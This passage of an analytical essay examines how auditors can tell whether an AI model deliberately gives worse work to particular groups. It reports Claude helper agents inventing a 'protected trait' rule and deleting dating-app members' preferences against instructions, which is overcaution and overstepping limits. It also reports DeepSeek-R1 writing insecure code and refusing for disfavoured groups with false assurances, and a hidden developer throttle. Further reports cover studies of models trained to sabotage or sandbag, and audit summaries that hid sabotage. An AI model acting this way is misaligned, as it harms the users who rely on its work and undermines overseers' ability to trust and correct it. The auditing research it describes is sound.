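| Young and Matthews | Yes | 3 or 5 | Several names; unchanged prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Paired medical questions | Yes | 4 | Innocent wording | Not reported | Partly |

Young and Matthews took the most precautions, but they varied the patient rather than the customer. The three tests of whether code security varies by customer each lacked at least one of these precautions: published placebo results, a correction for multiple comparisons, and a grader that could not see the label.

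A better test of the Tibet result need not be large. If the true difference between a control system in Tibet and one anywhere else is 4.4 points, and the assumptions about luck and label-by-task variation are the same as before, an auditor who planned this one comparison in advance could detect it 80% of the time with 80 tasks, each run ten times per label. That is 1,600 replies, about a twentieth of the number CrowdStrike collected from DeepSeek-R1. Adding five neutral regions as placebo labels would take another 4,000.

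## Does a measured difference between groups show intent?

A measured difference shows that the group label affects the model's work, but not why. Suppose a paired comparison with many runs per task finds a five-point drop that no placebo label produces. Chance and task difficulty can't explain the drop, so the label must have caused it, but there are still at least five possible explanations for why it had that effect.

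| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Associations learned in training | Worse work for many groups with a bad reputation, including some that nobody had a reason to target |
| A safety policy that reacts to the topic | A drop only on tasks that trigger a refusal or a switch to another model |
| A fault in the serving system | A drop that starts and ends on particular dates or affects only some servers |
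| A developer's choice | Internal documents, training data or an admission |
| A goal of the model's own | Actions that no honest mistake could explain, or statements of the goal |

Suppose that before the test, the auditor thought an accidental association was ten times as likely as deliberate training. If both would produce the same five-point drop, finding that drop should not change those odds, and neither should measuring it more precisely with more runs. To tell the two causes apart, the auditor needs evidence that would be more likely under one than the other.

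### Associations learned in training

CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek-R1's less secure code may be an unintended effect of training steps that DeepSeek may have added to make its models comply with Chinese rules. Those rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that could undermine national unity. The model may have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with negative characteristics, and this association may have affected its code. The firm thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek specifically trained the model to write insecure code.

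CrowdStrike calls this a possible case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks.

Some of the evidence points to training. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, so DeepSeek's servers and filters were not involved. It also tested a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found largely the same biases, often more extreme. If the original Llama model didn't already have these biases, the version DeepSeek trained probably learned them from R1's answers.

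But deliberate training would also change the weights, and its effects could pass to a smaller model in the same way. The results for different groups are more informative. One of the largest published increases in flawed code was for the Islamic State, which is disliked almost everywhere. A general association between disliked groups and bad work would explain this more easily than a plan to harm China's political opponents.

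CrowdStrike did not test its explanation. DeepSeek could compare versions of the model from before and after any political training. Outsiders could train another open-weight model on politically compliant answers that contain no code, then give it the same coding tasks. If its code became less secure for the same groups, this would show that political training can have this side effect, though not that it did in DeepSeek-R1.

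### What the visible reasoning adds

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so CrowdStrike could read what came before a refusal. The model would draw up a detailed plan for the task, often with code snippets, and then refuse in a single sentence. In its reasoning, it occasionally also wrote that "Falun Gong is a sensitive group" and that helping might be against policies, before deciding to focus on the technical side.

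This text makes two innocent explanations of the refusals less plausible. The model produced a workable plan, so the task was probably not too hard for it. In some cases it also mentioned the group as a possible reason not to help, so it had detected the name.

The text is much weaker evidence about anyone's intentions. A model can write that something may be against policies without any developer having written such a policy. The reasoning also leaned towards helping before the model refused, so the written argument doesn't explain the refusal. These cases were all refusals, and CrowdStrike reports no reasoning in which the model planned to put security flaws into code it did write.

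Written reasoning can be incomplete, so the absence of such a plan there doesn't rule one out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, reports that the model is often aware of being graded but does not always mention it.

False assurances in the answer are also ambiguous evidence of intent. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure payment code for a financial institution in Tibet and insisted that it followed "PayPal's best practices". The code wasn't valid PHP, the language it was meant to be in. A saboteur might write such a claim to discourage checking, but a model that had failed unintentionally might write it too.

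### A safety policy that reacts to the topic

A safety policy can lower quality for a group without mentioning the group. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that monitor requests for certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older Claude Opus model, and the user sees a notice. In the API, such a request is blocked by default and a reason is returned.

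Suppose a biology laboratory and a furniture shop both use Fable, which passes 80% of their tasks. If 10% of the laboratory's requests go to an older model that passes 60% of them, the laboratory's pass rate falls from 80% to 78%. A group label could also lower the pass rate in an audit. CrowdStrike's list included "a biochemical research lab studying Corona viruses", which might trigger a biology classifier even when the task is a login form.

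This explanation is easy to test when the provider announces each switch, because the auditor can record the notices and compare only the tasks that Fable completed under both labels. If the gap disappears, the policy probably caused it.

Changes to the blocking policy provide another test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. If blocking caused the gap, the gap should have narrowed with Fable 5.2, and more for a security firm than for a biology laboratory. This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of tasks that weren't blocked, because the new model could also be better or worse at either group's work.

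### Faults in the serving system

Providers have published detailed accounts of unintended quality drops. Anthropic traced complaints from August and September 2025 to three bugs. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a decline in the quality of the company's coding tool in spring 2026 to three changes. One, a lower default for how much the model reasons, was a deliberate trade-off for faster answers.

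| Problem | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong tokens produced on one type of chip | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Likeliest tokens sometimes dropped | 25 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 10–18 |
| Default reasoning effort lowered | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
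| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Users often noticed a problem well before Anthropic found the cause. The company received complaints in early August 2025 but didn't start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

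The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The server mix-up initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Even if all of the initial 0.8% had failed, a normal pass rate of 80% would have fallen by only 0.64 percentage points. In the earlier example of groups with separate tasks, a drop that small would probably go unnoticed even with 10,000 tasks per group.

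It also affected some customers far more than others. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get a long run of poor answers while another got none. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of affected requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. An organisation that used Anthropic directly could therefore have received worse answers than a rival on Google's cloud, although nobody had targeted either.

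Alternating the two labels from one account largely rules out this explanation, but the audit also has to use the same product as the affected group. The 2026 problems affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so an auditor who tested only the API would have missed them.

These accounts come from Anthropic, which has an interest in reporting bugs rather than choices. But the dates, products and affected models are specific enough for users to compare with their own logs, and Anthropic admitted that it chose the lower reasoning default.

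Some declines have no single cause. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints about its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small faults and gradual shifts in the model's behaviour, but no large fault that could explain a steady decline.

### A developer's choice

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately made Claude Fable 5 less useful for some work without telling the user. When the model detected requests about developing the most advanced AI models, safeguards weakened its answers. The original documentation said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

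The policy targeted a type of work, but it would mostly have affected the people who do that work. AI researchers called it secret sabotage. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible within about two days of the launch (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*; change log in the revised system card).

The public learned of this choice from Anthropic's documentation rather than from a test. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards affected about 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample of ordinary tasks would hardly ever have revealed them. A test of the right topic could have found a drop, but testers would have struggled to distinguish a hidden policy from ordinary weakness at difficult engineering.

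Even when a developer admits a choice, people can still dispute its motive. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for the same kind of research, which would increase the imbalance of power. The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* argues that the motive could be partly competition and partly safety, and considers both legitimate.

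A developer can also knowingly choose a change that lowers quality without wanting the drop. Anthropic knew from its tests that less reasoning made Claude slightly less capable, and accepted this in exchange for speed. If such a change hurt one group more than others, the drop would be neither an accident nor an attempt to harm that group.

### A goal of the model's own

A model might also do worse work for a group because training has given it a goal that conflicts with the group's interests, even if no developer wanted this. In its June system card, Anthropic assessed two such risks, that a model might undermine research at other AI developers and that it might undermine decisions within major governments. It rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low. In September, Anthropic raised the rating to low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, after incidents in cybersecurity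 tests.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch a model with such a goal. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and to behave normally elsewhere. Two other versions had no sabotage training. An automated auditing agent tested all five, and a researcher who didn't know which versions had been trained to sabotage had two hours to review the results.

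The researcher identified all three saboteurs with more than 97% confidence and flagged neither benign model, giving each less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur.

The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but its averages and overall summary obscured them. The benign versions also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, so the saboteurs' average scores did not stand out. The researcher found the examples by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Averages are the best evidence of a drop, but a few individual transcripts can reveal far more about its cause.

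The main limitation is that Treutlein and colleagues did not train these models to conceal what they did. The sabotaging models sometimes took destructive actions that no honest mistake could explain, or stated their goal outright. A targeted drop made up of ordinary-looking errors might leave no such evidence in the transcripts. When another model searched for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some even in the benign models' work.

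Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors might have to study average performance over many tasks to find subtle underperformance, but they had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively. Even if the agents improved, an average would not show what caused a real drop.

In December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a second, less encouraging experiment in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another team tried to identify them using ten methods. The second team had mixed success and sometimes accused benign models. Because detection was unreliable, a failed search for deliberate underperformance is weak evidence that there was none, and an accusation based on such methods needs independent support.

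### Accusations and confessions

In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the most detailed case. Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, used Google's Gemini 4 Neon to check the company's code for sabotage by Claude. According to Neon's output, Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone.

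A request to look for sabotage makes a report of sabotage more likely. A simple control would be to make the same request about similar code written by people or by another company's model. If Neon reported sabotage there too, its report about Claude would be weak evidence.

Keeper's logs are better evidence of intent. By the company's account, its machine-learning lead had told Claude to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. One of Claude's helper agents later classed ethnicity as a "protected trait", another added skin tone, and a third deleted the preferences as part of a bug fix. This suggests that Claude broke its instructions, apparently out of a misplaced concern about discrimination rather than a wish to harm Keeper. One of the two people Kozloski invited to check the logs noted that Claude had told an engineer about the deletion.

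Anthropic denied training Claude to sabotage work. Its spokesman, Edwin Arbus, blamed "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it makes for itself during long tasks. The company has an obvious interest in this explanation, but it fits Keeper's logs fairly well. If it is right, the drop came from a learned habit rather than a hostile goal, though the members lost their preferences either way.

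Asking the model doesn't settle whether the difference was intentional. When one user questioned Claude about the Keeper case, it called what happened sabotage but said it could not confirm or rule out a motive. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos* quotes the entrepreneur Drew Breunig, who points out that a model confronted after a disappointing session will usually apologise, whatever the quality of its decisions. If the model would admit fault either way, its admission can't show whether the fault was intentional.

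### Whether intent matters

The cause of the difference may not matter to the people who receive worse work. An attacker can exploit a missing login check whether it resulted from hostile intent or an accidental association. The affected group can switch models, remove its name from prompts or review the code more carefully without knowing the cause. CrowdStrike's advice that companies thoroughly test a coding agent in the setting where they will use it also applies whatever the cause.

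Waiting for proof of intent could also leave a group exposed indefinitely. Proving intent usually takes access to training data, internal documents or the model's weights, which customers rarely have. Requiring proof before anyone acts would favour developers who keep poor records or conceal their choices.

The repair, however, usually depends on the cause. A provider can reverse a faulty software update within hours of finding the fault. An association learned by an open-weight model is harder to remove, because other people already have copies and may have trained new models on its answers. If a model had a hostile goal, correcting one kind of bad code would leave that goal in place, and users would have reason to distrust the model's other work.

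The cause of a quality drop also affects how long an audit's result stays valid. An accidental drop should stay much the same until the developer changes the model. Someone who created a drop deliberately could respond to the audit by making the drop smaller or moving it to tasks the auditor didn't test.

Developers can still make some repairs before they have a full explanation. In 2025 Anthropic reversed its change to token selection on Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model. Similarly, a developer could retrain a model to remove a group-dependent drop in quality before finding out how it arose, then repeat the paired comparison to check that the drop was gone.

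Blaming a developer for a quality drop takes more evidence than justifying a fix. The same test result could come from a developer that trained a model to harm a group or from one that overlooked a side effect, and the first has done something much worse. But blame also depends on how the developer responds. If it receives convincing evidence of an accidental drop, could reasonably fix it and does nothing, the continuing harm is partly its choice.
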